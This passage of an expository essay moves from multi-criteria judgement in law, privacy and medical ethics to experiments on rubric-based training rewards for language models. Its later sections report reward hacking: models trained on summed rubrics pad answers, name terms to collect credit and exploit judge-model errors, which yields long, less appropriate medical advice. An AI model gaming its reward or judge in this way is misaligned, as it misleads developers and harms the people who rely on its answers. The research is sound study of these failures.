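The corrected rule does have one practical use, which is to remove overlap between criteria. For example, a rubric may give points for telling a patient to call an ambulance and additional points for conveying urgency. These criteria overlap, so their weighted sum counts the shared content twice. Removing the overlap makes the total more accurate even if the criteria don't interact.

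The finer description, "Stays silent about health when the claimant's duties depend on his health," describes behavior that is a fault in every conversation. A tester who wrote it down would catch the adviser's failure, but to write it, the tester would need to have thought of that claimant already.

The philosophers have refuted the assumption that contributions measured separately *always* add. One convincing counterexample is enough for that, and the Kantian table is one for anybody who shares the judgement behind it. But these counterexamples don't show how often a weighted sum gets moral decisions wrong, because philosophers choose striking cases and nobody has checked a random sample. A sum could be right in ninety-nine decisions out of a hundred and still be open to every objection that Kagan, Moore and Dancy raised.

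### Race and sex in the DeGraffenreid case

Five Black women sued General Motors (GM) under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination at work by race or sex. The case turned on whether one claim could combine the two. GM had cut jobs at its St Louis plant by laying off the most recently hired workers first. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. It hired 6 Black women for production in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974 it cut its workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378. Every Black woman in production lost her job, leaving the janitor as the only Black woman at the plant.

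In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri had already rejected the women's attempt to sue specifically as Black women. The judge held that they could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". On sex, he reasoned that GM had hired women before the Act took effect, so its seniority rule did not perpetuate earlier sex discrimination. Those women were white, and some of them made seats in what the plant called the cushion room, where no Black woman worked. On race, he thought the claims were viable but wanted them joined to another lawsuit against GM, and he dismissed the whole case after the judge in that suit refused. He also worried that the principles of "permutation and combination" would create ever more protected classes. An evaluator has much the same worry about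 120 combinations of seven characteristics.

Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, made the case famous. She argues that the court let white women's experience stand for sex discrimination and Black men's for race discrimination, so the law protected Black women only where their experience matched one or the other. She compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where someone can be injured by a car from any direction and sometimes by cars from several. Her claim is more careful than the slogan that oppressions multiply, because she distinguishes four cases. Black women sometimes suffer discrimination much as white women do, sometimes much as Black men do, sometimes as the two effects combined, and sometimes specifically as Black women, in a way that is not the sum of the two.

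Crenshaw also points out an inconsistency in how courts treat combined claims. A white man who alleges reverse discrimination is making one too. If he had to argue race and sex separately, the employer could answer the race claim by pointing to the white women it treats well, and the sex claim by pointing to the Black men. Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected such a man's claim for combining the two.

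The pattern resembles the constructed hiring table in which each race and each sex fares equally while Black women get nothing, but GM might well have failed a competent check on sex alone or on race alone. It conceded that it had kept all women off most of the assembly line until May 1970, and the trial judge excused this because of Missouri's laws on women's working hours and conditions. He never decided the race claim on its merits. The case does show that a rule allowing claims of race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not of the two combined, would defeat these plaintiffs even if GM had treated white women and Black men perfectly.

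The rule did not last in that form. The appeal court said it did not entirely agree with the trial judge's reasoning. After two new Supreme Court rulings, it upheld part of his decision on other grounds and sent part of it back. Crenshaw notes that other courts, including a federal appeal court in *Jefferies* in 1980, held that Title VII protects Black women.

Even when people can bring combined claims, their group may be too small for statistics to show discrimination. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), the plaintiff said that her employer had passed her over as a Black woman. The court would not let her represent all women and confined her to statistics about Black women. Black women held between 0 and 2.2 per cent of first-level supervisory posts in the years she complained of, while white men held more than 70 per cent. But the workforce included so few Black women that promoting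 two of them would have brought their share of supervisory jobs up to the expected level, and the court would not infer discrimination from a shortfall of two. Crenshaw treats this as another way in which the law erases Black women. It is also an ordinary sample-size problem that every auditor faces when splitting data into crossed groups. Crenshaw's preferred remedy, letting a plaintiff like Moore also rely on the figures for all women, would have eased this problem.

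### The same fact in different settings

DeGraffenreid concerns two qualities of a person. Privacy similarly depends on the setting. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that protecting privacy means keeping information flows appropriate to their context and consistent with that context's norms of distribution. This conflicts with a common way of scoring privacy, in which the evaluator lists sensitive kinds of data and checks that the system doesn't collect or reveal them.

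Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, says what an evaluator would have to specify instead:

- the actors: whom the information is about, who sends it and who receives it
- the type of information
- the transmission principle: the terms on which it passes, such as "in confidence", "with consent" or "as required by law"

In her example, someone applying for a mortgage signs a waiver so that the bank can get their credit report from a credit bureau. The applicant is the subject, the bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, the report is the information, and the signed waiver is the transmission principle. Changing one element can change the verdict. Sending the same report to the same bank without the waiver would be a breach. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives an example in which the type of information makes the difference. In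 a medical setting, it is appropriate for a patient to share details of a physical condition, but not their salary.

Nissenbaum argues that none of the three elements reduces to the others or can define privacy alone. She thinks past attempts to define it by sensitive data, or by the subject's control, were bound to fail. A new flow of information may also break existing norms and still be better than the old one. To judge it, she compares the interests of those affected, then general values such as fairness and freedom, and finally the purposes of the setting. For example, if lax access to medical records leads people to avoid diagnosis, it harms patients and undermines the purpose of healthcare.

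On this theory, the benefits adviser's privacy test was wrong from the start. A claimant who tells a benefits office about an illness to get a medical exemption is sending suitable information to a suitable recipient, so an adviser that never asks about illness is less useful without being more private. The city could therefore attribute its problem to a bad measure of privacy rather than an interaction between privacy and reliability, and a context-sensitive privacy score might have found the failure. But such a score would not be separate in the sense the city wanted, because nobody could compute it without knowing what the conversation is for and what the claimant stands to lose.

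Judging by context also has drawbacks. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis argues that the theory is too indeterminate to serve as a legal rule and would favour companies over the people who sue them. To apply it to a new technology, a judge would first look for a similar older setting, such as a public library for a search engine, and then ask whether any departure from the old norms serves good ends. Both steps leave room for argument, and Diamantis expects companies to win more of those arguments because they have more money and more experience in court. No record of decisions supports this prediction yet, and Diamantis allows that every rival theory of privacy may be worse. The worry also applies to AI evaluation, because a developer can dispute a verdict that "the flow was inappropriate here" far more easily than a count of leaked records.

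### Principlism in medical ethics

Medical ethicists have argued for more than thirty years about whether a short list of values can guide decisions. The list comes from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published in 1979. Its four principles are respect for autonomy (patients' own decisions), nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence (providing benefit), and justice.

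K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert attacked the four-principles approach to biomedical ethics in 1990 and named it "principlism". Annoni (2026), in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, sets out their case, which they later developed with Charles Culver. They argued that a principle such as Mill's principle of utility is shorthand for a whole theory, which people can consult when they are unsure how to apply the principle. The four principles have no such theory behind them. Each recalls a different thinker, such as Kant for autonomy and Rawls for justice, and the critics thought them little more than chapter headings for things to consider. On this view, the principles are unnecessary when they agree and provide no way to decide what to do when they conflict. *Compassionate Principlism* quotes their verdict that there is "no unified guide to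 action".

Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, replied that nobody should expect to apply the principles directly. He treats each as a firm obligation that only a conflicting obligation can override. People resolve conflicts by balancing the principles or by specifying them, which means adding detail until they fit the case. His example is a doctor who also does research, and whose obligations to future patients can conflict with her duty to do what is best for her present ones. One specification forbids doctors to use their own patients as research subjects. If that proves too strict, another allows both roles as long as the doctor tells the patient about them and any conflict of interest.

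This second specification adds a duty that applies only when two roles coincide, without raising the pass mark on beneficence or autonomy. Principlists can therefore accept that values interact and still keep their list, by adding a rule for each interaction they find. They have to notice each conflict first, which was easier in this case because doctors who do research have faced it for a long time.

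Clouser and Gert objected that two people can specify the same principles in opposite ways and each claim to have done it properly, with no impartial standard to decide between them. They thought this made the method better at justifying a decision afterwards than at reaching one. Beauchamp concedes that there are "tangled problems" about how to justify a specification. He relies on reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their confident judgements about cases until they support one another.

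Gert's group proposed their own procedure, which is to describe the case only by its morally relevant features, in terms anyone could understand, and then ask whether people would want everybody to know that such conduct is allowed in such cases. If all would, the conduct is strongly justified, and if none would, it is unjustified. If they disagree, it is controversial, and a person may choose whether to act that way. The procedure therefore also leaves some hard cases open, though it considers the whole case at once. Annoni thinks each side judges the other by standards the other doesn't accept, because Gert's group starts from a systematic moral theory and works towards medicine, while Beauchamp and Childress start from medical practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beauchamp and Childress have generally tried to absorb their critics' points, while Gert preferred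 to hold firm where they disagreed.

### From medical principles to AI principles

Lists of principles for AI resemble the medical list, and *AI Ethics beyond Principles* argues that the older dispute still holds lessons for them. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) drew on that dispute in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*. They observed that most published principles are so general that people who would disagree about any actual case can all endorse them. They advised focusing on tensions, such as the one between using personal data to improve public services and respecting the privacy of the people described. These tensions are usually trade-offs, which an evaluator who scores both sides will see, so the paper's argument is stronger against publishing principles than against measuring qualities separately.

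Mittelstadt's *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) argues that four principles worked as well as they did in medicine because medicine has four things that AI development largely lacks: a common aim and duties towards the patient, a long professional history, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. This bears on Beauchamp's reply, because specification can work when hospitals, review boards and professional bodies have spent decades doing it and can discipline people who do it in bad faith. An AI company that specifies "fairness" for its own product has fewer such constraints. Since 2019, laws and outside assessors have begun to supply some of the accountability, but hardly any of the shared history.

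Even a well-specified principle needs a measure. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, argue that the field's mathematical definitions of fairness, privacy and transparency are imperfect stand-ins that were developed in isolation from one another. They warn that meeting these definitions can give the false impression that a system respects the values themselves. They ask developers to consider the effects of each definition where people will use the system, as well as the technical conflicts between definitions. Their argument fits the benefits adviser more closely, since its matching answers satisfied a definition of fairness while a disabled man lost his income. But this is a position paper, which makes the danger plausible without measuring how often a system satisfies the definitions and still does harm.

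Other critics object to how lists affect the people who use them. Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 sets of guidelines and found accountability, privacy and fairness in most of them. He suggested that these topics are popular partly because engineers can treat them as problems with technical fixes. He warned against relying on "checkbox" guidelines alone and wanted more attention to the character and judgement of developers. His warning is a reasonable inference from the guidelines, but reading them can't show how people behave when they use a checklist.

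### What practitioners wanted from a fairness checklist

For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners who build AI products at 12 technology companies. They interviewed some of the practitioners about how their teams handled fairness, then held workshops with practitioners to revise a draft checklist until it suited the way product teams work. The final checklist covers six stages of a product: envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve. At each stage, it asks teams to think about who might suffer harm and to consult those people. It also states that completing the items will not guarantee fairness.

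The practitioners shared several of the critics' fears. They expected that colleagues under pressure to ship would tick the boxes without thinking, and they doubted that a yes-or-no item could capture a question that depends on the product and its users. They were especially wary of a list that would reduce fairness to a technical property. Many wanted items that would start a discussion rather than set a pass mark.

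They also saw benefits that philosophical critics of lists seldom consider. In many teams, fairness work depended on one or two committed people who raised it on their own initiative, without a formal process and at some risk to their standing. A checklist endorsed by the company would give such a person a legitimate reason to stop a meeting and ask about fairness. It could also turn individual efforts into a routine that continues after that person leaves. Neither benefit requires that fairness be separable from other values, because the checklist helps by prompting someone to look, much as surgical checklists do.

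Madaio and colleagues found that the benefits would depend on the organisation. If managers reward speed and ignore the problems the checklist reveals, the advocate has little more than a document to cite. The study recorded what practitioners needed and expected, but did not compare products built with and without the checklist. It therefore doesn't show whether the checklist reduced harm, or whether the discussions it prompted revealed any failure that a separate fairness score had missed.

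## Experiments on rubric rewards

In training experiments, researchers can train the same model several times on the same written criteria, change only how a program combines the marks, and compare the resulting answers. This comparison was not possible in the study of fairness checklists. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, largely with medical questions, where one missing piece of advice can matter more than the rest of the answer.

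### From marks to a reward

As a formula, the usual weighted-sum reward is

*R* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*s*ₘ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Each *s* is the judge model's mark of 1 or 0 for a criterion, and each *w* is that criterion's weight.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose a man with crushing chest pain asks what he should do. The one essential criterion is that the answer tells him to call an ambulance. Two important criteria ask for likely causes and warning signs, and three optional ones ask for advice on rest, the tests a doctor might run, and clear headings. The weights total 3.3. An answer consisting only of "Call an ambulance now" earns 1.0/3.3, or 0.30. A long answer that meets every other criterion but never mentions an ambulance earns 2.3/3.3, or 0.70.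 The short answer would score higher only if the ambulance criterion had a weight above 2.3, the combined weight of all the others.

Such a weight is even less likely in a long rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reproduces a rubric for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. It has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, while repeating the patient's statement that the pain began after the accident earns 8.

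Gunjal and colleagues distinguish two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a program computes the weighted sum. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria, with labels such as "essential", and gives the answer a single overall rating from 1 to 10. The team trained the same small model both ways on medical and science rubrics. Both versions beat the untrained model, and implicit aggregation did best overall. The team concluded that explicit aggregation offers more control and is easier to interpret but "can be brittle", and left the choice to practitioners.

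A criterion's assigned weight may also differ from its actual influence. Some developers replace the marks of 0 and 1 with a continuous score for how confident the judge is that an answer meets the criterion. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that a criterion's influence then depends on its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that meet the criterion and answers that don't. If the gap is 30 for one criterion and 10 for another, the first has three times the influence at equal weights. Rescaling the scores to make every gap equal did not help. On one dataset, it reduced the share of answer sets that one judge ranked entirely correctly from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent. One reason is that rescaling magnifies noise in the scores for criteria with small gaps, where the judge can barely tell which answers meet the criterion.

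### Higher coverage and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, examined the effects of a summed reward in more detail. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model with four billion parameters. The model wrote eight answers to each medical question, a judge model scored them against a rubric, and training reinforced the answers that scored above their average.

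The study then measured two scores on HealthBench, a public benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations. *Coverage* is the score on criteria specific to each question, the same kind of score that training raises. *Appropriateness* is the score on a second set of criteria, written by practising doctors and kept out of training. These criteria test whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular person, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

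Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Reporting only coverage would have made the trained model look better overall. A model twice the size showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell early, from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. One of them is that an emergency referral should not be "overly verbose, unclear, or indirect". Two other judge models compared answers from before and after training without seeing a rubric. One chose the answer from before training in 66 per cent of the pairs where it picked a winner, and the other did so in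 94 per cent.

### Grouping the criteria

The study's remedy is the all-or-nothing grouping mentioned earlier, with two to five groups for each rubric. If *G*ₖ is the product of the marks in group *k*, and *W*ₖ is the sum of that group's weights with minus signs removed, the reward is

*R* = (*W*₁*G*₁ + *W*₂*G*₂ + … ) / (*W*₁ + *W*₂ + … )

A criterion that describes behaviour to avoid gets a mark of 1 when the behaviour is absent. The marks in each group are multiplied together, so a single 0 makes the product 0, and easy criteria can no longer make up for a missed one in the same group.

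Grouping also changes what the model gains by improving. Under a plain sum, a slightly better chance of meeting a criterion raises the expected reward in proportion to that criterion's weight, however the rest of the answer turns out. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that an answer meets criterion *i*. If the criteria are independent, the gain from raising *p*ᵢ under grouping is

∂E[*R*]/∂*p*ᵢ = (*W*ₖ / total weight) × (product of the other *p*s in the group)

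Suppose a group of three equally weighted criteria carries 30 per cent of the total weight. The model meets the two easy ones 90 per cent of the time and the third, an emergency referral, 10 per cent of the time. Under a plain sum, the expected reward rises at a rate of 0.1 as the chance of meeting any one criterion increases. Under grouping, the rate is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243 for the referral and 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.027 for each easy criterion, so the same improvement raises the expected reward nine times as much when it is in the referral. The drawback of grouping is that if the model meets each criterion only 10 per cent of the time, every rate falls to 0.003 and training gets a weak signal.

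Passing some groups can still largely make up for failing another. The study sorts the car-accident rubric into emergency recognition (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that fails the first group and passes the other three scores 174/233, or 0.75, without telling a crash victim to seek urgent care.

In practice the judge reads a whole group of criteria and returns one verdict on it, so no program multiplies the marks. In the simpler version, the judge sees the original criteria word for word, with an instruction that all must hold. The full version, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a short paragraph with a failure clause, which names something that fails the group regardless of the rest of the answer. For the crash victim, an answer fails the group if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

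The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. Each trained row is an average over three training runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Plain sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Plain sum, critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
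| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Whole list scored at once | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Grouping the same words recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and scoring the whole list at once recovered nearly 40 per cent. Shorter answers recovered almost nothing, so length alone does not explain the fall. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria didn't help either, but this was a mild test because only 13.5 per cent of the criteria counted as critical. If critical and other criteria had similar average weights before the change, the others would still have outweighed the critical ones afterwards.

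Training with each of these rewards made the model's answers less appropriate. A strong penalty for departing from the original model brought ProRubric's appropriateness to 53.6, but coverage rose only to 28.4, so the model had barely changed. However, the original model's short, cautious answers miss most of the content that the question-specific criteria require.

Partial credit, in which the judge rates each group from 0 to 3, did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and the study does not claim that the strict version is better. In the successful versions, the judge never scores a criterion on its own and adds that score to the total. With a single group, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets, which gives training nothing to reinforce and may explain the lower coverage.

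Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, raised appropriateness to 66.3. For this test, the study trained the model to imitate answers that the makers of the rubric dataset had selected by rubric score, keeping the best of six for each question. The gain may have come simply from the selected answers being better than anything the small model could write. Still, the result suggests that a rubric score can be reliable enough for choosing among a few answers but not for use as the reward over hundreds of training steps.

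The medical result does not carry over evenly to other subjects. Summed training lowered appropriateness, measured on four general criteria such as addressing the main request first and leaving out unhelpful material, by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue. It raised appropriateness by 16.0 points in writing, and the study does not establish why. In science, grouping the original wording or scoring the whole list recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Science criteria often require a derivation, not just a mention of the right term. ProRubric did slightly worse than the plain sum on a test of literature summaries, which are meant to be broad.

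### Missing criteria or summing

A different team, which included Gunjal, had already seen the same reversal and explained it differently. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with a summed reward and a fairly accurate judge. They asked three leading models from different companies to compare answers from before and after training. These models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the base model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

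The judges without the rubric still rated completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety from 1 to 7, then gave an overall score that did not have to be the average. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and the overall score by 1.02.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics leave out. They sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check, and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6 per cent rewarded avoiding errors and other faults. This imbalance is natural because a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5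 per cent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims.

The team describes this evidence as correlational and did only one training run for each setup. It repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where avoiding faults carries 22.5 per cent of the weight. The two kinds of judge reached opposite decisions, in the expected direction, on 33 per cent of the prompts that both decided, compared with 70 per cent before. This partly fits the explanation, but the judges without a rubric also recorded a smaller fall in overall quality on HealthBench, 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The trained model was the same and these judges never saw the criteria, so at least some of the difference must come from the questions.

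*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to summing instead, because appropriateness rose when only the way the criteria were combined changed. But the study also provides good evidence that the criteria themselves are at fault. Keeping the plain sum and adding one criterion, that the answer should address what the person asked, stay in scope and suit that person, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost exactly what grouping achieved with the original wording. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric gave 43.1. The added criterion alone gains 8.2 points, ProRubric alone gains 10.8, and the two together gain 17.1, which suggests that they mostly correct different faults. The gain from the added criterion somewhat overstates its benefit, since it asks for nearly the same thing as the doctors' criteria in the final test.

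A second experiment in the study helps to separate the explanations. Before any training, it edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how each reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Edit to the answer | Plain sum | Groups, original wording | Whole list | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
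| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The first row supports the case against summing, because a plain sum rewards inserting a term and grouping the same criteria removes that reward. The second row supports the case against omission. The rubric does not forbid needless tests, yet the whole-list rating fell by 4.5 points, so the judge was apparently applying unwritten standards. ProRubric's failure clauses add such standards explicitly. Both methods therefore change the standards as well as how the scores combine, so grouping with the original wording is the cleanest evidence that summing itself does harm.

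The third row does not fit the simplest version of the compensation explanation well, because deleting the most important advice lowers the score very little under any of the four rewards. Under grouping, this is probably because the untrained model's answers seldom completed a group, so they had little credit to lose. Grouping seems to help mainly by no longer rewarding padding, and much less by protecting the one decision that matters.

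These failures involve both omission and compensation, and the answer about the feverish baby also resembles an interaction failure. Each of its paragraphs might be sound advice on its own, but together they make the part a frightened parent needs hard to find. The doctors' criterion catches this because it tests how the referral relates to the rest of the answer, which doctors knew from experience to check. But neither study produced a model that passed everything and still did harm. The summed model scored only 32.1 out of 100 for coverage, so the all-must-pass rule would have rejected it.

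### Credit that depends on another criterion

Sometimes an answer deserves credit on one criterion only if it also meets another. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, give the example of a patient whose potassium level is normal. One criterion asks the answer to explain that 3.9 millimoles per litre is normal, and another asks it to conclude that low potassium is probably not the cause of the symptoms. An answer that gets the first point wrong but the second right has reached its conclusion by luck, yet simply adding the scores gives it full credit for that conclusion. Penalties can be misapplied in the same way, since an answer should lose points for omitting a medical caveat only if it gives medical advice.

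The team's method discounts such credit by degrees. A language model first reads the rubric and marks which criteria depend on which. If *p* is the judge's estimate that an answer meets a criterion, and *q* is the corresponding figure for its prerequisite, the criterion counts as

*p* × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × λ)

The constant λ is the fraction of credit a criterion keeps when its prerequisite is not met. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion does not apply without the prerequisite. A criterion with several prerequisites gets one bracket for each, and the brackets are multiplied together.

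The potassium example is a strong prerequisite. Suppose the judge is 90 per cent sure that the answer states the right conclusion. The table compares the discount with a strict gate that removes all credit when the judge puts the prerequisite below 50 per cent:

| Judge's estimate for the prerequisite | Plain sum | Strict gate | Gradual discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2) = 0.86 |
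| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.9 × (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.2) = 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.9 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2) = 0.25 |

In the middle row, the judge can't determine whether the answer explained the potassium level properly, and the gate counts that uncertain result as a definite failure.

Lv and colleagues trained two models with each method and tested them on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. The first model's average score was 66.4 with the plain sum, 64.0 with the strict gate and 72.6 with the gradual discount. The second model's averages were 66.6, 64.1 and 73.9. On the medical benchmark, discounting with randomly assigned dependencies scored slightly below the plain sum, so the gain came from using the right dependencies and not from discounting in general.

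Better wording alone produced more than half of the gain. When the team wrote each dependency into the text of the criterion and used a plain sum, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the full method. The team acknowledges that the method can't supply a criterion that the rubric's author forgot.

The strict gate may have done poorly where grouping succeeded because the two rewards handle the judge's mistakes differently. A gate relies on a separate verdict for each prerequisite, so errors accumulate. If the judge recognises a met prerequisite nine times in ten, a criterion with two prerequisites keeps the credit it deserves only 81 per cent of the time, and one with eight keeps it only 43 per cent of the time. In the grouping experiments, the judge read each group as a whole and gave one verdict, so its errors did not multiply in this way. A weak judge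 may also have hurt the gate's results. Lv and colleagues used the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B during training, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that a related model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreed with their panel on only 61.9 per cent of medical criteria.

Annotators checked part of this explanation by labelling 300 cases by hand. In those cases, the gradual discount kept 65 per cent of the credit that answers deserved, and the gate kept 23 per cent. But in a larger set that the team sorted by the judge's own scores, the figures were 27 and 19 per cent, a difference too small to explain the gap in results on its own.

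The two studies also measured success differently. Lv and colleagues scored the final models with the same kind of rubrics used in training, which corresponds to coverage. The gate might have scored better or worse on held-out criteria like the doctors'. Neither study found an advantage for strict rules over gradual ones. Partial credit matched strict grouping in one, and gradual discounting clearly beat strict gating in the other. These results support making the credit for one criterion depend on the others, but they don't support a rigid all-must-pass rule as a training reward.

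### Model judges, doctors and safety

Language models marked nearly all of these answers, and a model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes as well as a rubric's gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this using the criteria that, according to the training judge, the model had begun to satisfy during training. With GPT-4o-mini as that judge, the share of these criteria that all three leading models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during medical training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. In the largest class of errors, about a third, the judge accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. That is a bad sign for grouping, which relies on the judge checking that every item holds.

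Randomly dropping criteria during training is a partial defence against gaming the rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on a summed reward and scored it with two judges. On a medical benchmark, the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell. The team then removed a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would always raise the reward. On a science benchmark, dropping about half the criteria reduced the decline after the peak from 21.5 points to 16.4. Most of the decline remained, but since the criteria and the summing were unchanged, keeping the target fixed seems to contribute to it.

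The measured damage also depends on the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its test with a judge from the same family as the training judge. Appropriateness then fell only from 78.0 to 69.8 under the plain sum, and ProRubric with partial credit reached 78.7, slightly above the untrained model. A judge from a third family rated every version it scored below the untrained model, as the main judge had. The main judge's agreement with doctors, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average doctor. On criteria about how complex an answer should be, which bear directly on a dispute about overlong answers, the figures were 0.45 and 0.57.

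Only one of these studies had people compare finished answers. In a blind test of 250 pairs, annotators preferred answers produced with Lv and colleagues' gradual discount to those produced with the plain sum in 72.9 per cent of the pairs that were not ties. They judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether they were medically correct.

Answer quality also covers much more than safety. In the main medical comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, the safety rating fell by only 0.15 points on the seven-point scale, a twentieth of the fall in conciseness, and on HealthBench it rose by 0.03. Six of the 34 kinds of criterion that the doctors agreed on for HealthBench concern emergency referrals, and the others cover matters such as communication, asking for context and expressing uncertainty. A fall in appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0 therefore doesn't mean that dangerous answers doubled.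 To measure how often the trained model would delay an ambulance, researchers would need to score the emergency cases separately, preferably with doctors as judges. The test should also run over several turns, because a parent who receives a 10,890-character answer about a fever can write back and ask whether to go to hospital.

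## Experiments on training for several objectives at once

A rubric's criteria describe details of a single answer, whereas an objective is a broad quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, that developers train a model to improve in. They usually train a separate preference model, also called a reward model, for each objective. If a reward model gives two answers scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)), so a lead of 2 points means about 88 per cent. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a harmlessness score of 3 shows that an answer is probably safer than one that scores 1, but not that it is safe.

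### Fixed and changing weights

The simplest way to combine the reward models is a weighted sum with fixed weights. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) object that developers often choose the weights subjectively and that a poor choice can make training neglect an objective.

Other methods change the weights during training, often using each objective's gradient, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises that objective fastest. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) picks the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. If the result isn't zero, a small step in that direction improves every objective. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, point out that MGDA improves all objectives at the same rate, even when one is already near its best and another has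 far to go. It also favours short gradients. If two gradients are perpendicular and one is four times as long as the other, MGDA gives the shorter one 94 per cent of the weight. Their method, GAPO, rescales the gradients first so that training concentrates on the objective with more room to improve.

### Safe RLHF

A developer can also maximise one objective under a limit on another. The best-known early example for language models is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Annotators labelled an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on harmlessness, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

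A limit needs a meaningful zero, which ordinary reward models lack. Dai and colleagues therefore trained a cost model on both the rankings and the safety labels, so that harmful answers tend to get a cost *C* above zero and harmless ones a cost below it. With *R* for the helpfulness reward, their goal was to

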